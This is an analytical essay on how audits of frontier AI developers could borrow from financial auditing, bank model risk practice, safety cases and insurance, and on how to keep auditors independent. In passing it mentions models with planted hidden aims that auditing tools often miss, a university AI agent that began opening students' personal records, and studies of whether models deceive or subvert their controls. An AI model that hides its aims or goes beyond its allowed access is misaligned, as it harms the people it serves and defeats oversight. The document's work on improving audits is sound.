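People who want AI audits to copy finance may have either of two practices in mind. One is the yearly audit of accounts, in which an outsider judges a company's past figures against accounting rules. The other is the year-round work, done mostly by a bank's own staff, of managing the risk that the bank's forecasts are wrong. A large bank uses both, for different purposes. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that writers on technology regulation often seem to treat compliance, risk assessment and auditing as the same thing.

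### The audit risk formula

An accountant can't check every item in a company's accounts and has to decide how much checking is enough. Many use this formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For the furniture shop, inherent risk is the chance that the stock figure would be materially wrong if the shop had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the shop's controls fail to prevent or correct such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The product of the three is the chance that the auditor approves a materially wrong figure.

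Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and judges the inherent risk to be 0.8 and the control risk 0.5:

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The auditor's tests may therefore have at most a one-in-eight chance of missing a material error. If a material error means that at least one sofa in 20 has the wrong value, a random sample of n sofas has at most a 0.95^n chance of missing them all. That chance falls below one in eight when the auditor checks 41 sofas.

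For a bank that reads the clean opinion, the risk that the opinion is wrong is slightly higher than 5%. Of 1,000 shops like this one, 400 would have a material error that their controls missed. The auditor would catch 350 of those errors and miss 50. If the auditor also approved the 600 correct figures, 50 of the 650 clean opinions, or 7.7%, would be wrong.

Auditors use these numbers to organise their judgement, and the numbers are not measurements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, defines each kind of risk in *AS 1101* but does not multiply them. An older PCAOB standard on sampling, since replaced, did include a version of the formula that split detection risk into two parts, and it warned that the formula left out some factors.

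### When nobody knows the inherent risk

The table shows how the shop auditor's work changes with the first two numbers, for the same 5% target.

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Sofas to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 41 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 59 |

An auditor who knows nothing about the shop can assume the worst and check 59 sofas. That is only 18 more than in the worked example, a small burden because inspecting a sofa takes little effort and usually reveals the error.

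An AI auditor often can't make up for ignorance with more testing, for example when checking Fernhill's claim that its model has no hidden aims. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in models, the best auditing tool led to a correct guess in 58% of runs, even with ten guesses allowed. If the same tool missed 42% of real hidden aims, the auditor could reach the 5% target only if inherent risk times control risk were below 0.12.

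The auditor would therefore have to know before starting that there was less than a 12% chance of a hidden aim that Fernhill's own checks had missed. Nobody has counted how often frontier models acquire hidden aims in ordinary training. If the chance is 1%, the audit risk is 0.4%, and if it is 50%, the audit risk is 21%. An auditor who can't tell whether the chance is nearer 1% or 50% has no basis for signing.

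Records of past failures would help with less exotic risks, but many organisations don't keep them. Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's AI agent that was supposed to answer general questions, such as ones about the academic calendar, but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but they didn't record the incident because no rule required them to. August asks every client for records of such near misses, and most have none. An auditor who took the lack of records as a sign of low inherent risk would do too little testing.

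### How banks manage the risk of their models

Banks use models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default or how much their traders could lose tomorrow. Most of these models are statistical formulas, not chatbots, but a bank can lose a lot of money by trusting a bad one.

The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April. It replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter, so anyone who proposes SR 11-7 as a template for AI companies is proposing withdrawn guidance.

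The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed. Much of this happens through validation, in which validators check whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. They usually validate a model before the bank first uses it. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The bank should also assess its models together, since several may depend on the same mistaken assumption.

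Validators can be the bank's own employees, although ISO/IEC would class their validation as first-party work. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of their review more important than their place in the organisation. A bank's internal auditors may then check whether the validation was rigorous, without repeating it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that AI developers set up a similar function. A third-party auditor could examine how well that function works without replacing it.

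The guidance is a fairly weak precedent for strict oversight of AI. It has no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the other two regulators, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. A bank that wanted to use Fernhill's refund agent would have to work out suitable controls from its general risk practices.

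International rules on trading risk are more demanding. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation worldwide, expects a bank that measures this risk with its own models to have a risk control unit independent of its traders. The unit reports every day on how the bank's exposure compares with its trading limits. The bank must also hold capital, which is funding from its owners that can absorb losses.

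Fernhill could copy most of these practices for its refund agent, but some make much less sense for biological weapons.

| Bank practice | Refund agent | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Staff who didn't build the agent test it and can delay its release | Biologists who didn't build the model challenge the tests |
| Limits | The agent stops paying after $5,000 of refunds in a day | Fernhill blocks an account after repeated dangerous requests |
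| Stress test | Testers send a sudden flood of false claims | Testers switch off the safeguards |
| Capital buffer | Fernhill sets money aside to repay shops | Money could compensate some victims but not undo an attack |
| Backtest | The shop compares forecast losses with actual ones | There are too few events to compare |

### A backtest worked through

A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. Each day, a bank's model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

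An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, so even an accurate model will usually have at least one.

Zero to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (often called yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. The bank's capital requirement depends partly on a multiplier, which is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model for this purpose.

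The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show how often models of different quality land in each zone:

| Share of days on which losses exceed the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter pass mark would catch more bad models but reject more good ones. The Basel Committee found no single pass mark that kept both errors low, so it created the amber zone, where the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information before the supervisor acts.

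AI auditors could use a similar test for Fernhill's refund agent. Each morning, Fernhill would forecast a sum that the day's improper refunds should exceed only 1% of the time. It would then check a sample of payments to estimate the actual loss. If the estimated loss exceeded the forecast on ten days out of 250, the contract could require Fernhill to lower the agent's refund limit until it found the cause.

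They could also copy the Basel Committee's rule on missing data. If a bank's forecast or result for a day can't be calculated, that day counts as an exception. Under the same rule, Fernhill could not improve its record by losing its logs.

### Why a clean record says little about a disaster

Suppose a bank's trading positions expose it to a ruinous loss that happens on average once in a century. The bank has about a 99% chance of avoiding the loss in a single year, and about a 90% chance of avoiding it for ten years. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 300 years without such a loss to show, with 95% confidence, that the loss happens less than once a century, and its traders and markets would have changed completely long before then.

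The backtest also counts exceptions without measuring their size. If two banks' models forecast a limit of $10 million every day, and each bank's losses exceed it on three days, both banks would be in the green zone. This would be true even if the first bank lost $11 million each time and the second lost $11 million twice and $5 billion once, which might bankrupt it.

Banks have partial remedies for this. The Basel Committee requires them to calculate what their current positions would lose in a period of market stress, and the result affects how much capital they need. Banks can use data from past crashes for this, though the next crash may be different.

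Developers of frontier models have no such history for biological attacks or hidden aims. They can test a model with its safeguards off, which shows how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail. A year in which nobody used Fernhill 3 in an attack is therefore weak evidence that nobody will do so next year, especially if Fernhill is about to release a more capable version.

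### The case for compliance audits

Because auditors can't calculate the risk of a disaster, many people would prefer them to check whether companies meet specific requirements. If a standard requires Fernhill to run its biological-weapons test with web search switched on, Fernhill knows in advance what the auditor will look for. The auditor can determine whether Fernhill did it, and customers can compare Fernhill's result with a competitor's.

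Specific duties also make it easier to hold auditors liable. A court could identify the mistake if an auditor certified the test without checking the web search setting. But if the auditor had only judged the risk to be "low" before a disaster, the auditor could reply that unlikely things sometimes happen, and the court might be unable to tell whether the auditor had been careless.

Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on the history of financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. These standards would cover a system's data, model and deployment. The White House accord lacks such standards, and Desai warns that two developers could both keep the same promise under it with audits of very different rigour.

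Established standards don't yet exist for the most dangerous abilities. Lee Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, raised this objection early, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They call compliance audits the ideal where they are possible, but "at present inappropriate" in many areas of AI governance because standards are still emerging. They therefore use "auditing" to include risk assessments and tests for dangerous abilities.

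Governments and standards bodies have since written many rules, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's code of practice and the Illinois Act, which weaken the objection for some subjects. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI safety to check whether two people approved every copy of the weights. But in September 2026, Krywko still found no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Bramwell (2026) similarly reports in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state has ordered an audit by a profession that does not exist.

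A premature standard can also do harm, because developers might concentrate on passing the test it names while a more serious danger went unexamined.

### The case for continuing risk assessment

A risk assessor can change the tests as soon as a new danger appears. Sharkey and colleagues want audits to track changes in a system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world. In their example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers might still get the answer if it can browse the web and find a calculator. They recommend an audit before a developer gives a system more affordances, such as internet access or a wider release, and suggest releasing a system in stages, with an audit before each stage.

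For Fernhill's refund agent, that would mean a new assessment before a shop connected the agent to its bank account, even if the last yearly audit was only a week old.

Supporters of compliance audits can reply that a standard could require this. It might require Fernhill to assess every new tool before release, have someone outside the development team approve the assessment, and record any disagreement. A compliance auditor could then check a sample of releases. This works well for ensuring that the assessments happen, but not for ensuring that they are good. Fernhill could still comply even if its assessors asked the wrong questions every time.

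Continuing assessment is also expensive, and evaluators already struggle to test new models before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rising computing costs are straining them, just as models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. Reassessing a system every time it gains a new tool would be harder still. Developers would probably have to do the routine assessments themselves, with outsiders checking a sample and concentrating on the largest changes.

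Risk assessments are also harder to compare than compliance findings, as the ones that platforms wrote under the EU's Digital Services Act showed.

AI developers can copy banks by hiring validators and setting limits, but in banking these measures have force because a supervisor can act on a bad result. When a bank does badly in a backtest, for example, its supervisor can demand more capital. In the US, no regulator has a general power to make Fernhill reduce its risk when an assessor is worried.

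### Could a standards board settle the argument?

A board that regularly updated the rules could combine fixed duties with changing methods. For example, it could keep the requirement to test for biological risks but replace a test that had become too easy. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes permanent bodies to develop and revise auditing methods, and warns that separate national efforts could produce overlapping rules.

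In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's own regulator for US brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The proposal would centralize more of the technical work, but the body's board would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Its members might agree much more easily on how to run a test than on what score should stop a release.

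Until somebody makes that decision, auditors should keep the two kinds of work separate. They could certify that Fernhill carried out specific duties and also publish a risk assessment that gives their reasons, doubts and any disagreements. METR's reviews of Anthropic already resemble such an assessment. Readers could use the certificate to compare companies and the assessment to learn about dangers the standard missed. Combining both in a single "pass" would make the judgement about risk look more certain than it is.

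This arrangement would cost more than a compliance audit alone, and companies might advertise the certificate while ignoring the assessment. A law could reduce that problem by requiring them to publish both together.

### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company makes the argument and the reviewer looks for flaws in it. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas installations.

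Fernhill might claim in its safety case that releasing Fernhill 3 with its current safeguards adds less than a stated amount to the risk of a biological attack over the next six months. It could support this with findings that the filters stop 90% of would-be attackers, monitoring catches 90%, and 90% lack the laboratory skills to use the model's help.

If these barriers fail independently, the share of attackers who get past all three is:

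0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

But people skilled enough to get past the filters may also be good at avoiding detection and working in a laboratory. In the worst case, the same 1 in 10 attackers gets past all three barriers. A compliance auditor could confirm all three findings without noticing this problem. Someone reviewing the safety case should ask how the findings combine, and whether the argument still holds if someone steals the weights.

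Safety cases suit systems that change often, because the developer can list the assumptions behind the argument. If Fernhill's case assumes that the model has no access to laboratory robots, connecting the model to one would invalidate the argument until Fernhill revised it and the reviewer reassessed it.

Independent review doesn't guarantee that a safety case is sound. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, even though an outside company had acted as independent adviser on it. An official review later found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer that needs a safety case to release a model it has already announced could easily make the same mistake.

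For Fernhill, the main thing missing is the "stated amount" of acceptable risk. A regulator or legislature would have to set it, because Fernhill could choose a figure that its argument already supports. Somebody would also need the power to delay the release if the argument failed. Reviewers need better evidence about hidden aims too, since tests often miss them and a well-organised argument can't make up for that.

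### Letting an insurer price the findings

Insurance could spare the auditor from deciding what counts as safe. The auditor would measure how often something goes wrong, the insurer would set a premium based on that rate, and the company would decide whether to pay it or fix the problem.

Suppose the refund agent handles 2 million conversations a year and the average improper refund is $60. If the auditor finds one improper refund per 10,000 conversations, the expected loss is 200 × $60, or $12,000 a year. At three per 10,000, it is $36,000. The insurer would add to this its costs, a profit and a margin for the uncertainty in the auditor's estimate. Fernhill could then work out whether a better filter would save more than it costs. AIUC already sells insurance for AI agents alongside its AIUC-1 certificate.

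The same calculation is nearly useless for a catastrophe. Suppose a biological attack would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year if Fernhill 3 has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of contributing to such an attack, and $100,000 a year if the chance is 1 in a million. No auditor today could tell the insurer which figure is closer to the truth.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would make an insurance market possible. With verification, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that left its weights unprotected, or charge it more. But an insurer that had confirmed Fernhill followed its procedures would still not know how likely a catastrophe was, so the market would also need better evidence about probabilities.

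Insurers would also have to allow for many claims at once. House fires mostly happen separately, so premiums from thousands of homes can pay for the few that burn. If thousands of shops use the same AI agent to handle refunds, one new way of tricking it could cause losses at all of them on the same day. Insurers could limit how many businesses they cover that depend on the same model, but they would need to know which model each business depends on, and a business may not know which one its software supplier uses.

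Finally, a developer has little reason to buy insurance for damage it could never pay for. If Fernhill is worth $20 billion, a $100 billion claim would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only the $20 billion. A legislature could require a minimum level of insurance, as the US does for nuclear power. Operators of large reactors must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, contribute to a shared pool. The law also limits their total liability. A similar scheme for AI would need rules on which harms a developer must pay for, records of incidents and near misses, and an insurer willing to offer cover with very little data.

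## Can auditors stay independent of the companies that hire or host them?

In most current arrangements, the AI developer chooses the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and reads the report before the public does. It often pays the auditor too. These powers can let the developer influence the report without asking anyone to lie. For example, an auditor can find a serious fault and still describe it mildly.

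### How dependence changes a report

Fernhill could read three audit firms' past reports and hire the most lenient firm. It could also drop a firm that criticised it, and other firms would notice, as they may have when X replaced FTI. The six companies in the White House accord have the same freedom, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a financial reason to avoid losing that client. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the work for five more years. If an adverse opinion raises the chance of immediately losing the client by 30 percentage points, giving that opinion costs the firm an expected 0.3 × $1.5 million, or $450,000. Firms that sell other services to the same client have more to lose. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million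 for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt.

A company that sets an audit's scope can leave out an awkward question. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes. This makes sense for flaws that attackers could use, but it also lets the company announce the problem and the fix together, which makes for more favorable headlines.

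A company's edits to a review can matter even when the conclusions stay the same. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR recommended, among other things, that OpenAI give clear criteria for its danger thresholds. To discuss how OpenAI had followed this up, METR compared the published paper with an earlier draft. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to outside advice, and such evidence is already hard to find.

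### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have their pollution audited, and they used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules that changed this practice, and compared them with the rest over two years.

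| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Rechecks | Not a routine part of the audit | A second team repeated a random sample of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year |

The researchers also had readings retaken at plants in the usual system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

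Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement relative to how widely the readings ordinarily vary. The improvement came from changing only the audits, while the legal limits stayed the same.

The study is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. It can't show which change had the largest effect, because all the changes were made together at the same plants. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a much smaller effect.

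### Rechecking an audit without a meter

In Gujarat, the second team could take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with the first. Some AI audits can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that Fernhill's agent turned down 291 of 300 improper refund requests, a second auditor can run the same requests on the same version of the agent. The second auditor can also check another 40 of the 240 times staff copied the weights for missing approvals.

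Nobody can directly measure whether an AI system has hidden aims or poses very low risk. So if one auditor finds no hidden aim in Fernhill 3 and another suspects one, a regulator can't tell whether the first was dishonest, careless or right.

A regulator could instead test the auditors by giving them a mix of harmless models and models in which researchers had planted a fault, then recording how many they classified correctly. This would expose auditors who find nothing because they hardly look, but not those who work hard on the regulator's models and go easy on paying clients.

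Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and only a few organisations can examine them closely. Random assignment does less good when the same few auditors keep getting the same few clients. A developer also has a better case than a factory for objecting to a particular auditor, who might see trade secrets and soon afterwards work for a rival. And a state regulator could punish the plants for a bad pollution reading, while an AI developer in Illinois faces no direct penalty for a bad audit.

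Even so, the main lesson from Gujarat applies to AI audits. The auditors there had to report a number, and most of the false numbers favoured the client. An AI auditor who writes "we consider the risk low" has far more room to favour the client without writing anything provably false.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to the passage quoted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Anthropic would start at once, without waiting for its rivals.

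Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and access like that of its own risk teams. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement is meant to be permanent. Ough (2026) writes in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators could publish key findings on risks, incidents and practices, and describe the access they did or didn't receive.

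Anthropic could redact proprietary information, though it could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Much of what an evaluator sees inside an AI company is proprietary, including the evidence behind most unfavourable findings. Anthropic could therefore leave a criticism in the report but remove the evidence that would convince readers of it.

In October, Anthropic put the plan into practice with METR and narrowed the redaction terms. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say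 publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR had accepted redaction of any non-public information in the November report on research at Anthropic, so that report's heavy redactions don't show how the narrower terms work in practice. Under the narrower terms, the risk of helping other developers shouldn't be enough to justify redacting details unless they fall into one of the agreed categories.

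Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names two other evaluators, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. One of its conditions is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines. Accenture is a harder case than METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier, whether or not it owns shares.

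### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's plan within hours and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms of these pilots are narrower than the promise of embedded assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*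 (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Permanent | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
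| What the company can redact | Agreed categories only | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Needs confirmation of what employees said | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can the evaluator disclose the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that restrict when Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer says that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, and a careful auditor would look for a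 second source anyway. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that documents are least likely to contain.

Staff who are not on a pre-approved list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who fears for their job is unlikely to raise a concern through a channel that the company watches. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) sees OpenAI's recent firings as a warning against letting AI companies supervise themselves.

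OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though the details are not final. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

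Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal activity of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. The work could well make the models safer, but a firm is hard to call independent when the company it examines reportedly considered buying it recently.

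### Friendship, pay and capture

Maurice Chiodo objects to embedding evaluators in companies partly for social reasons. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and a desk also get invited to staff drinks on Friday, and then have to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would gradually adopt the company's view of what is normal.

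Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, and the two demands conflict. An auditor who visits twice a year will form fewer friendships with staff, but will also hear fewer admissions from them. One compromise would be to rotate the embedded auditors and have colleagues who never worked in the building write the conclusions. Those colleagues would have to rely on the embedded team's account of the evidence, but would find it easier to question a draft that was too lenient towards the company.

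An auditor that works closely with a company can still judge it independently. METR had worked with Anthropic for months when it publicly judged the company's evidence on automated research inadequate. But this is one case, from a time when Anthropic had publicly asked for scrutiny. We can't infer from it how METR would behave after five years in the company's office, or whether a company that disliked such a finding would invite METR back.

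Karpf objects that the pay gap between evaluators and AI company staff threatens the evaluators' independence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 at the next desk would sooner or later apply for one of those jobs, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired by Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable.

Employers can reduce this problem with a cool-off period, during which an evaluator may not join the company they examined. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include a section on these periods and on disclosing conflicts. Evaluators who give up such jobs will want higher salaries, which somebody has to fund. METR, which relies on donations, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so evaluators can raise large sums without charging the companies. But donors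 have their own opinions and investments, and AI safety is a small field in which many evaluators and company staff know each other.

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks admit examiners because the law requires it, and that the monitoring works because of the threat of heavy fines. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would hurt its reputation. That offers some protection, but the protection is weakest when a finding is so damaging that ending the arrangement looks less harmful to the company than continuing it.

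Legal authority doesn't prevent capture either. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had a public employer and legal authority, both of which METR lacks.

### Does the right to redact defeat the purpose?

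Chiodo objects to companies having any right to redact audit reports. Taken literally, this would require companies to let auditors publish anything, including how to get dangerous biological instructions out of a model. Some redaction is clearly in the public interest, so the useful questions are who decides what to redact and who can see the full text.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions there. This prevents OpenAI's managers from withholding findings from the people who oversee them. It gives outsiders less protection, because the committee is part of the foundation's own board. If an outside regulator received the full report and could overrule redactions, OpenAI would have to justify each one to someone with no stake in its reputation.

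OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction than most redactions. A company's newest and most capable models are often unreleased. If Transluce found that such a model regularly deceived its users inside the company, the committee would learn this but the public would not.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is for a regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois could collect a fee from each large developer, keep a list of qualified firms, and send one to Fernhill at a fixed price. The companies could easily afford this. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum for an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, so auditing six companies would cost at least $6 million a year, a tiny fraction of their revenue.

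A firm paid a fixed fee will be inclined to do a week's work rather than a month's, since it earns the same for either. To counter this, the researchers in Gujarat rechecked readings and later paid for accuracy. An AI regulator would have to recheck what it can, such as logs and test scores, and read the auditor's working papers to assess the rest.

Auditors can cut the financial tie more simply by refusing payment. Transluce is accepting no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and took no compensation for an audit at Google DeepMind. But an unpaid auditor still depends on the company for access and may want to be invited again.

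Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors but does little about conflicts of interest. Gujarat's auditors had the state regulator's approval throughout the years they reported false readings. Accreditation would help more if the accrediting body also inspected finished audits and could withdraw a firm's licence.

Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, using a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then discount a report accordingly, but they can't tell what a less dependent auditor would have found. A buyer who sees the same disclosure in every report will also soon stop reading it.

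### Making false assurance expensive

Liability works on the auditor's side of the calculation. In the example above, an honest adverse opinion cost the firm $450,000. To make the dishonest one a bad bet, the expected penalty has to be larger:

chance of discovery × penalty > $450,000

If rechecks expose one false opinion in five, a penalty of just over $2.25 million is enough to deter them. If rechecks expose only one in 50, the penalty has to exceed $22.5 million, which would bankrupt many small firms. Liability therefore works well for claims that someone can check, such as whether Fernhill ran its biological-weapons test. For a claim about hidden aims, the chance of discovery may be very low until something goes badly wrong.

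Heavy liability can also make honest auditors timid. They might disclaim an opinion on every difficult question, as auditors did with platforms under investigation in the EU, or leave the field to firms with less to lose. A legislature could limit this by making auditors liable for skipping required work or hiding what they found, but not for a reasoned judgement that later proves wrong.

### Should governments do the auditing?

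If the client's influence is the problem, a public body could do the audit. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who audits what in nine high-risk areas, mostly in the US, including aircraft, radio devices, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They divided each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

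Governments did more of the work themselves when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive or the market had few companies. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body only judged the auditors.

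Frontier AI meets all of these conditions for close public involvement. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that need only a model's outputs. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, paid from a mix of taxes and industry fees.

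The study describes what governments chose but does not measure whether their choices worked. In aviation, for example, the US regulator delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A public body that lacks the staff to do its job can become as dependent on the company as any private auditor.

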